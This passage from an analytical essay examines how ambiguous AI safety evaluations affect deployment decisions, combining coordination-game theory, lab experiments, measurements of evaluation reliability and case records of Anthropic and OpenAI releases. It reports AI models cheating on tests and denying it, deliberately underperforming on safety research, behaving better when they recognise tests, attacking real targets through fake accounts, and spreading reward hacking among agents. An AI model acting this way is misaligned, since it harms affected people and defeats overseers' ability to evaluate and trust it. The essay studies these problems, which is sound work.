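| It is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

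If λ is 0.55, the usual 50% chance that the other player deploys is not quite enough at the cutoff, and the rest must come from the chance that θ is above 1, where the project succeeds whatever the other player does. Noisier signals make that more likely, so players deploy after slightly worse results. Ambiguity makes players require better results, because the worst case for deploying is now an accurate signal. If λ is 0.45, noise mainly adds a chance that θ is below 0, where the project always fails, and both noise and ambiguity make players more cautious.

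A good test would therefore use a game in which ambiguous signal quality and low signal quality have different effects. In a 2021 draft of the theory, Ui states that the two can have opposite effects and cites data from the experiment as support. The experiment is the only direct evidence for a central prediction of the theory, and it comes from one of the theory's proponents. Without the numbers, readers cannot judge how strong the support is.

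It also fits poorly with the experiments on known noise. If noise made Kawagoe and Ui's lenders more willing to deploy, they behaved as the theory predicts, unlike the students in Norway and New York. The difference could come from the payoffs, the number of players or chance. Adding a treatment with ambiguous signals to Szkup and Trevino's game, where the theory predicts a wide gap, would be one way to find out.

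Both lenders' signals had the same unknown spread, so the design did not cover Laskar's worry that a player's own test may give too favorable a result while the other player's does not. Developers who use different tests face that problem too, and no experiment described here tried to measure it.

### Sources of unknown accuracy

Experiments without coordination isolate how people learn from a signal they can't fully trust. In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources* (2025), Yucheng Liang gave people information from sources whose accuracy might be high or low. Under standard theory, if a source is equally likely to be right 60% or 90% of the time, a person should treat it as right 75% of the time. Liang found that people reacted less to uncertain sources than this benchmark implies, especially when the news was good.

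Epstein and Schneider's theory predicts the weak response to good news, and Ui's developers need to respond this way to hold back after a pass. But the theory also predicts a strong response to bad news, whereas Liang's participants responded only somewhat more to bad news than to good, and weakly to both.

That difference could restore an equilibrium that Ui's theory removes, in which all developers deploy whatever their tests show. In the pass/fail game, suppose all the other developers deploy regardless of their results. A developer with a fail should deploy too if it gives the good state a probability above one third. The maxmin developer lowers the probability from one half before the test to 0.1, and someone who follows the benchmark lowers it to 0.25, so both hold back. But a person who moves less than two thirds of the way from one half to the benchmark still has a probability above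 one third, and deploys. The equilibrium would therefore return if developers reacted that weakly to bad results.

Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva tested the updating rule more directly in *Ambiguous information and dilation* (2023). People bet on a draw from an urn with known contents and then received a message about the draw. A second urn, with unknown contents, determined whether the message was true.

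Suppose a bet wins half of the time and a message says that it has won. If the message could be anything from always true to always false, the probability that the bet has won could be anything from 0 to 1. Economists call this widening of a single probability into a range "dilation". A maxmin player who updates prior by prior should value the bet much less after the message, whatever it says. The maximum-likelihood rule makes the same prediction, because the probability of each message is the same however truthful the source is.

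People who liked ambiguity raised their valuations, as the theory predicts, but those who disliked it mostly did not lower theirs. The latter result counts against prior-by-prior updating for the people Ui's theorem describes. They may have ignored a message they could not interpret. They may also have stuck to a plan made beforehand, as Hanany and colleagues recommend, since a bet that ignores the message wins half the time regardless of how truthful the source is.

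This may not apply to every safety evaluation. The message in the experiment might have been more likely to be wrong than right, whereas in the pass/fail game everyone knows the test is right at least 60% of the time. People who ignore the first kind of message may well pay attention to the second. The experiment is closer to Beauchêne and colleagues' strategy of sponsoring an ambiguous test of a rival's model. Customers who behaved like Shishkin and Ortoleva's participants would ignore the test, still give the rival's model its original 80% chance of being safe, and switch.

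Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, are less dismissive of such strategies. They found that ambiguous language in messages changed the behaviour of people who were good at Bayesian updating. For those in this group who disliked ambiguity, a significant part of the effect came from a wish to reduce it, which is the mechanism in the theory. But they also found a second effect, which appeared even in people who were neutral towards ambiguity. A vague report may therefore influence readers who don't dislike ambiguity, so an analyst cannot take its influence as evidence that they do.

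*Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, by Larry Epstein and Yoram Halevy (2024), identifies choices that reveal a person's attitude to information with several possible interpretations, and looks for such choices in an experiment. A person may dislike betting on an urn with unknown contents but not mind an unclear message, or the reverse. If so, the standard method since Ellsberg, which is to sort people by their choices between urns, may not identify those who would respond to an ambiguous safety evaluation as Ui assumes.

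### When people can trade

In *Information Ambiguity, Market Institutions and Asset Prices*, Te Bao, John Duffy and Jiahua Zhu tested Epstein and Schneider's prediction about asset prices by giving participants news of unknown quality about an asset. When participants predicted its value individually, they responded more strongly to bad news than to good, as the theory implies. The asymmetry was smaller in a market that cleared at a single price and smallest in a double auction, where buyers and sellers post offers continuously.

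In the double auction, the sellers' reactions offset the buyers', as maxmin implies. When the news is good, buyers fear that it is uninformative, while sellers fear that it is accurate and that the asset is selling too cheaply.

The sellers are in the same position as the customer in the previous section who is deciding whether to stop using a model, so their reaction is better evidence of ambiguity than the buyers' reluctance, which could be disbelief. Their reaction also gives some support to the prediction that doubtful tests make developers slow both to launch a model and to halt one, although nobody in these markets had to coordinate.

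Developers deciding whether to deploy have no such market to average out their reactions. Each acts on its own assessment, so the results for individual predictions, where the asymmetry was strongest, are probably more relevant.

### From students to companies

The experiment closest in subject to AI is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs were described in an earlier section. Its main finding, stated in the title, is that falling behind a rival leads players to cut corners. Ui's games lack this motive because all players start level and move once. The experiment is more relevant to competition than to ambiguity, because its payoffs use a single probability of disaster rather than a risk that each company learns about from a private test.

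Researchers can also run many such games cheaply with language models as the players. Agreement between models and people would be weak evidence about companies, since the models were trained on a great deal of text about these games and how people play them. The models' choices would matter more directly if companies started to delegate deployment decisions to them.

The students in these experiments had little at stake. Szkup and Trevino's participants earned about $30 for a session of 60 to 90 minutes. With the noisiest signals, departing from equilibrium cost them about 60 cents (1.7 tokens) on average, which gave them little reason to change their strategy. Companies have far more to lose and can hire people to work out the best strategy. They can also talk to each other, which these participants could not.

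In other ways, laboratory conditions suited the theory better than conditions in an AI company would. Participants knew the payoffs, the distribution of θ and, in the experiments on noise, exactly how accurate their signals were. They also learned the true state after every round. Developers rarely have any of this information. If more noise makes people cautious even when the rules are this clear, there is little reason to expect companies to respond to poor tests as the equilibrium requires. The experiments are less informative about the exact cutoffs companies would use, because cutoffs depend on the payoffs and two people coordinate more easily than ten.

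Experience could make companies behave more as the theory predicts, as it did for players in the main version of Cabrales and colleagues' game. But companies make few such decisions, and each concerns a new model and often a new set of tests. First-round choices, where Helland and colleagues found their reversal, may therefore be the best guide to what companies do. In Szkup and Trevino's game, the reversal remained even after 25 rounds of practice.

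The weak response to good news is the finding best supported outside the laboratory. Liang also examined how share prices react to analysts' earnings forecasts, treating analysts with no record of past forecasts as the uncertain sources. The pattern matched the experiment's, even though professionals trade large sums in this market. Those traders could check a forecast against the company's results a few months later, whereas a developer that relies on a flawed safety evaluation may never find out how accurate it was.

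## Measurements: what safety evaluations are like as signals

In Ui's linear game, a test result is the truth plus an error. The error is as likely to overstate a model's safety as to understate it, its precision lies somewhere in a range, and each developer's error is independent of the others'. A better result is always better news, and all developers start from the same set of priors. Researchers who measured safety evaluations in 2025 and 2026 were asking other questions, but their findings bear on each of these assumptions.

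### Sampling error and what it leaves out

By mid-2025, language models were outscoring experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much such models helped in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

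The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. They badly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval. So the trial does not rule out that the models more than doubled a novice's chances. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A trial that size would be expensive, but the uncertainty it would remove is ordinary risk.

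Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. People with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and an analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that success was about 1.4 times as high with models, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Confidence intervals don't account for the difference between what the written tests measured and what happened in the laboratory. A written exam with 1,000 questions can measure a score of 50% to within about three points, but it provides very little information about this difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to ask good questions or notice wrong answers, and that text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

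The trial also has validity problems. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, but only four hours of training with the models, which a determined attacker could easily exceed. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A developer in mid-2025 would have had to choose between a precise measurement of something fairly remote from the danger and a noisy measurement of something closer to it, and there is no agreed formula for weighing the two.

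### How wide the range is

Small changes in a test can change its result. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine and did not disclose this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability", asking the model to rely on its own thinking, and it used the engine in none of five attempts. The second sample is small, but 95% confidence intervals put the first rate above 83% and the second below 53%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

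The true cheating rate is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether it counts as cheating for a model trained to use tools to use one when the instructions are vague. Reasonable people could disagree about that, and running the test more times would not settle it.

Capability tests have a similar problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on how much computation an AI agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast AI appears to be progressing. An evaluator that stops at a low limit will understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, by an amount that depends on the attacker's budget.

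Evaluators can narrow some parts of the range. They often rely on people or other language models to spot cheating, and Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds opportunities to cheat into the tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. AISI used a language model to search for cheating but checked it against examples that people had found by hand, and it presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. Developers in the launch game need a minimum for the quality of a test when they must be more than 50% sure of success. Work of this kind provides one for detecting cheating within the test, but not for how well behaviour in the test predicts behaviour elsewhere.

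### Models that recognise tests

An error centred on the truth averages out over many runs. That fails if a model behaves differently because it has recognised the test.

The best-documented example began in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval, but the attempt failed.

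In October, AISI (2026) reported that in simulated versions of this scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. In its own simulation, Anthropic also found that newer models did less harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that the two organisations explain the improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful only because they had noticed the test.

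One informal experiment helps a little to separate the two explanations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task in which models tend to cheat and added a line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less even without the line, which is consistent with better training, but it also reacted far more strongly to being told about the test. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The task was artificial and Fable 5.2 may already have found it suspicious without the added line, so its cheating rate in ordinary use could be higher than 34%.

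Recognizing a test may also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still caused harm at rates that Anthropic found concerning, but in every case they had first stated that their environment was simulated. They were right, and they might have behaved better towards real people.

Readers therefore face a bias of unknown size and direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, a judge with access to the model's internal states concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic estimated neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour. Suppose the audit found misconduct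 in 2% of transcripts. If we know nothing about how an unsuspecting model would have behaved in the 43%, its overall misconduct rate could be anywhere from 0 to 45%. The upper end is very unlikely, but ruling it out would take evidence from outside the audit.

Correcting for recognition requires measuring it, which is also hard. An evaluator could set aside the runs in which the model mentions being tested, but this might miss many cases. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models. In each, a simple statistical probe of the model's internal activity could tell evaluation questions from real users' messages, at its best picking the right one out of a pair more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal measure of awareness and the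 stated one never exceeded 0.19. Asking the model directly does not solve the problem either, because the question itself may make the model suspect a test, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) observes.

The probes may be responding to the style of benchmark questions, which differs from that of ordinary conversation, and this would be less worrying than suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats reactions to a test's format and genuine awareness as separate possibilities. It argues that a safety claim based on benchmarks can mislead unless it specifies which one was measured. But *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 15 models, found that internal signs of recognizing a test grew with model size. Tests may therefore become more biased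 as models improve, even if the tests don't change.

### Finding a danger and finding nothing

If a model carries out an attack in a test without cheating, it is capable of that attack, but a failure doesn't show that it is incapable, because it may have run out of computation or underperformed on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that an OpenAI model underperformed on purpose on work meant to make AI safer.

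The same asymmetry applies to tests of behaviour. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous, and some share of the dangerous ones recognise the test and always pass it. The test flags the other dangerous models 90% of the time and safe models 2% of the time. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous after each result.

| Test result | No dangerous models recognise the test | 80% of them do |
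|---|---|---|
| Danger found | 98% | 90% |
| Nothing found | 9% | 46% |

Uncertainty about how many dangerous models recognise the test hardly affects how to interpret a result that shows danger, but it makes a clean result almost impossible to interpret. The developer in the earlier examples deploys only if the chance of danger is at most one third, so to deploy after a clean result, it would have to be confident that fewer than about 43% of dangerous models recognise the test. Repeating the test would not help, because the models that recognise it would pass every time.

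This is much more like the unknown bias in Laskar's model than the unknown precision in Ui's main example. Low precision makes both good and bad results weaker evidence, whereas recognition mainly weakens the good ones.

The argument depends on false alarms being rare. If safe models often do harm in what they correctly take to be simulations, harmful behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous. With a false-alarm rate of 30%, and 80% of dangerous models recognising the test, a model caught misbehaving would have only a 38% chance of being dangerous, which is lower than before the test.

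*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's study, gives a reason not to excuse models in this way. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid, and in July some of the targets were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The report found similar results in models from other companies, and recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. That seems right for Mythos 5, which could not reliably tell simulated targets from real ones. It is less clearly right for a later model that does harm only in simulations and always identifies them correctly, but an evaluator would have trouble proving that a model is like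 that.

### Do evaluators make the same mistakes?

A second test adds much information only if it does not tend to make the same errors as the first. Suppose that half of all models are safe and that each of two tests gives the right verdict 80% of the time. Passing one test raises the probability that a model is safe to 80%. Passing the second raises it to 94% if the tests' errors are independent, and to 86% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the errors always coincide, the probability stays at 80%.

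AISI and Anthropic used different methods on Mythos 5, and both found it the most aggressive of the models they compared. Their agreement is good evidence for the ranking and suggests that such tests are informative. It is weaker evidence that newer models are safe, because both organisations tested them in simulations of the same incident. If the newer models behaved well because they recognised a simulation, both sets of results would be misleading in the same way.

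Government institutes sometimes test the same model together. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published joint assessments of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. A joint report pools expertise, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much two separate assessments would have differed. AISI also gives away its testing software, and an international network of institutes meets to agree on best practice. This probably makes individual tests better and their remaining errors more alike.

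In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. This is closer to an independent second opinion because each company used tests that the other had not designed. If the companies did this regularly and also both tested the same models, outsiders could estimate how strongly the companies' errors are correlated.

Some errors clearly recur. CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests and found models obtaining solutions they weren't meant to have and exploiting weaknesses in the grading. AISI found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in that study cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Such cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so two institutes that miss it would both overstate the danger from the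 model's hacking skills and overlook the danger from its dishonesty.

In the theory, errors that partly overlap favour a single equilibrium but also make a joint release of an unsafe model more likely.

### What 25 scenarios can show

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a cheating rate for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments and every variant runs five times. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

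Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the decimal places suggest more precision than the test has. Two models could both score 8.0%, one by cheating in 8% of runs in every scenario and the other by always cheating in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest. The second model would score exactly 8.0% every time the test was repeated, but a new set of 25 similar scenarios would typically shift its score by about five points. Running each scenario more times would not reduce this error. Low scores have the same weakness, since a model that always cheats in one out of every twenty kinds of situation has a 28% chance of showing no cheating on 25 scenarios drawn at random.

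The situations that arise in real use are not a random sample from a benchmark, so the error in other settings could be larger. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. A customer who relied on the first benchmark would think the two models equally honest, while one who relied on the second would think Opus 5.5 about three times as likely to cheat.

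The other agents a model works with may matter even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, those with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. The effect persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. An accurate score from agents working alone could therefore be a very poor guide to how the same model behaves in a team.

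Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the claim that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about major ones. This is plausible for models that score high on cheating. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But a model that rarely cheats on minor tasks may still cheat when more is at stake, or when its inputs no longer suggest that anyone will check.

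Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. This protects the scores from one source of error but makes them harder for readers to check. The scores are still an improvement on most publicly available safety data, which, according to InternetUA, come from developers' evaluations of their own models.

### When a better score is worse news

Tests that models can recognise may violate A3, Ui's assumption that a higher signal is better news under every prior. Suppose 60% of models are safe, 30% are dangerous and careless, and 10% are dangerous and good at recognising tests. They produce these results:

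| | Never cheats in the test | Cheats occasionally | Cheats often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Dangerous and careless | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Dangerous and recognises tests | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that a model with this result is safe | 63% | 88% | 11% |

A model that cheats occasionally is more likely to be safe than one that never cheats, because a model that recognises tests would usually produce a perfect record. The developer that needs a two-thirds chance of safety would release the model with the slightly worse record and hold back the one with the perfect record. These percentages are invented, but A3 fails even if a developer only considers them possible. Ui's theorem then no longer guarantees that developers use cutoffs.

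Evaluators sometimes react this way already. When Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of peralice's tasks, its honesty seemed nearly unbelievable. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers its code used in some solutions. Overall, peralice thinks the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that it improved mainly at avoiding the kind of trap the benchmark sets.

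A model can also do well on one danger and badly on another, in which case no single score measures its safety. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. The successor may have improved generally, or the two tests may measure different things.

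Still, poor results seem to mean roughly what they should. A model that cheated in 62.8% of runs on a test and then behaved impeccably for customers would be unusual. The trouble with A3 is mostly with clean results, which are what developers have when they are deciding whether to deploy.

### Do developers share one set of priors?

The organisations closest to these tests interpret the same results differently. Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models attacked less in simulations but emphasise different causes. Hoang and the chess test's original author disagree about whether any cheating occurred. The forecasters in Hong and colleagues' study expected several times as many novices to succeed as actually did, which suggests that even specialists start with beliefs based on little evidence.

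This differs somewhat from the disagreement Kuhle modelled, in which every player is confident of a different view. Anthropic says only that training may have contributed, and AISI says only that it can't exclude recognition. The ranges of probabilities they consider possible could overlap almost entirely, with each organisation emphasising a different end. Whether this is disagreement or ambiguity matters because only ambiguity consistently pushes players towards the constant-payoff action. Asking developers what range of probabilities they consider possible, and what range they think their rivals consider possible, would help to distinguish the two.

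| Assumption about signals | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability is a range, with no single agreed value | Written tests differed from Hong and colleagues' laboratory results, and one definition took Hoang's cheating rate from 20 in 20 to 0 in 5 | Well supported |
| The test might be worthless | AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model, but clean results may reflect recognition | Unlikely for found dangers, possible for clean results |
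| Errors are centred on the truth | Telling a model about the test cut cheating from 34% to 7% in peralice's experiment, while other models did harm only after calling the setting simulated | Fails, and the direction of the bias varies |
| Errors are independent across evaluators | CAISI and AISI both found cheating in their own tests, and AISI and Anthropic simulated the same incident | Fails in part, by an unmeasured amount |
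| A higher score means a safer model | Gray Swan's scores differ too widely for chance, but Fable 5.2 combined little cheating with false claims about its work | Reasonable for bad scores, doubtful for nearly perfect ones |
| All players share one set of priors | Anthropic and AISI emphasise different explanations of the same improvement | Probably fails, though their ranges may overlap |

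## Case records: how developers acted on inconclusive results

When a test result has several plausible readings, a maxmin developer acts on the worst of them, and a developer in a coordination game also considers what its rivals will do. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have explained enough of their decisions to check both predictions, but only roughly, because the companies chose what to explain and have good reasons to look responsible.

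### Safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required these protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could give a certain level of help with weapons of mass destruction, and for any model that Anthropic had not established was far enough below that level. Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 although it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them.

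Like maxmin, this rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. But it doesn't treat every result as alarming, since Anthropic had earlier concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the measures before it had a model that needed them, which presumably made it easier to be cautious when Opus 4 was ready.

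A company may also have reasons to describe a result as inconclusive that have nothing to do with the result. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked whether calling the measures provisional meant that Anthropic had technically not broken an earlier commitment.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology, a level it defines as being able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that there was no definitive evidence of this. The results were mixed:

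| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on virology problems | No better than earlier models, but above the human average of 40% |
| 108 faulty laboratory protocols to correct | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Ten hard questions that need a literature search | Four right, against an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |
| Designing new biological threats, judged by experts | No significant help beyond existing resources |
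| Three to five hours of use by each of seven experts | Large potential benefit to people with laboratory experience, but some errors that could cost them months |

OpenAI gave two reasons for caution. Its tests could only set a lower bound on what the model could do, and earlier models had already been close to the threshold, so a series of small improvements could together cross it. The second reason doesn't depend on a worst-case rule, because if the last model was just below the threshold and the new one is somewhat better, an ordinary best estimate might put the new one over it. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way and justified it in almost the same words.

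Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. The alternative under discussion was to release the model without safeguards, not to withhold it.

### Between deploying and holding back

Ui's games have no such middle option. The earlier example, in which deploying gains 1 if a model is safe and loses 2 if it is unsafe, can show how much this option matters. Suppose a developer can also release the model with safeguards, which reduce the gain to 0.7, because they block some legitimate users, and the loss to 0.3.

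| Action | Expected payoff if the chance of safety is 75% | Worst case if it is between 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy without safeguards | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Deploy with safeguards | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

A developer that uses its best estimate and a maxmin developer both choose safeguards here, so the choice doesn't show which rule a company follows. The rules lead to different choices only when a developer thinks danger is fairly unlikely but can't rule it out. For example, if the best estimate of the chance of safety is 88% and the range is 70% to 95%, a developer using the best estimate releases the model without safeguards, because its expected payoff is 0.64 without them and 0.58 with them. A maxmin developer uses the 70% figure and adds safeguards, because its expected payoff is then 0.40 with them and 0.10 without them. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were probably not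 such cases, since both companies thought danger was a serious possibility.

The middle option also changes the effect of ambiguity, because doubt about the tests now pushes developers towards a guarded release, whose payoff varies less with θ. A maxmin developer holds back only if the chance of safety might be below 30%.

That result assumes that the safeguards work. If the developer can't rule out that they are useless, the worst case for a guarded release is a 60% chance of gaining 0.7 and a 40% chance of losing 2, for an expected payoff of −0.38, so the developer holds back after all. Customers and rivals may well have this doubt even when the developer doesn't. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, argues that OpenAI's security standard is vague and that outsiders could not disprove a claim to have met it.

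### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and the higher CB-2 for new ones. In June, it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, while calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September model, Mythos 5.1, again placed it below CB-2, with some uncertainty, and the company kept the same biology safeguards.

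In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to work on a difficult research problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

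Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have changed it, and doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. Because Anthropic didn't state a number, outsiders can't tell whether it acted on its best estimate or on the worst reading it thought plausible.

There is some reason to think it was the best estimate. Under the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4, a model needs stronger protections unless the company can show that it is well below the threshold. If Anthropic had applied that rule, the "much less clear" judgement in June might have been enough to trigger them. But that comparison is shaky, because the policy has changed since 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that by August the company had also updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may also find it easier to act on the worst case when the next level of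 protection is ready and affordable, as it was for Opus 4.

The evidence for all these decisions comes from documents that companies published to explain a release. A developer that ignored an inconclusive warning would have little reason to write about it, so the public record probably makes developers look more cautious than they are.

### Rules that mention competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the "High" label, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

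Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would be adding little to the total risk. The players in Tan's race model reason the same way.

Both clauses make weaker safeguards a strategic complement, but they differ in what a company has to know before using them. OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released something, so if every company had only this clause, none could use it to go first. Anthropic's could apply when a rival was about to pass a threshold. Two companies that each suspected the other of neglecting safety might then both relax their rules, and neither could easily check whether its suspicion was right.

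The policies containing these clauses are changing quickly. In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, partly on the grounds that one company's restraint achieves little if others carry on. OpenAI wrote a newer governance framework to comply with California and EU law, and expects to update it as its processes and legal duties change. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, so the 2025 clause may be changed or removed.

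Neither company cited a competitor clause to explain the releases and pauses described here. Rivals may still have influenced these decisions, since a company can change its schedule or thresholds without invoking a clause.

### From selected organisations to everyone

In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and limited the model to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had therefore restricted the model on evidence that was partly inconclusive.

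On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August to catch fewer harmless questions, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

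A developer that fears the worst reading until it learns more would block nearly everything and relax the rule later, but so would a developer with an ordinary best estimate and a crude filter that needed improving. Under the arrangement in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, and organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

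Anthropic did not wait for rivals before either release, so its decisions looked little like the launch game, in which deploying alone fails. By August, Axios was reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have developed models dangerous enough to need the same precaution. It is also hard to judge how much restricting Mythos Preview achieved, because no one can observe what attackers would have done with an unrestricted version.

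### The pauses

Between August and November 2026, the two companies announced four interruptions to their work:

| Company | What it interrupted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | Its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model |
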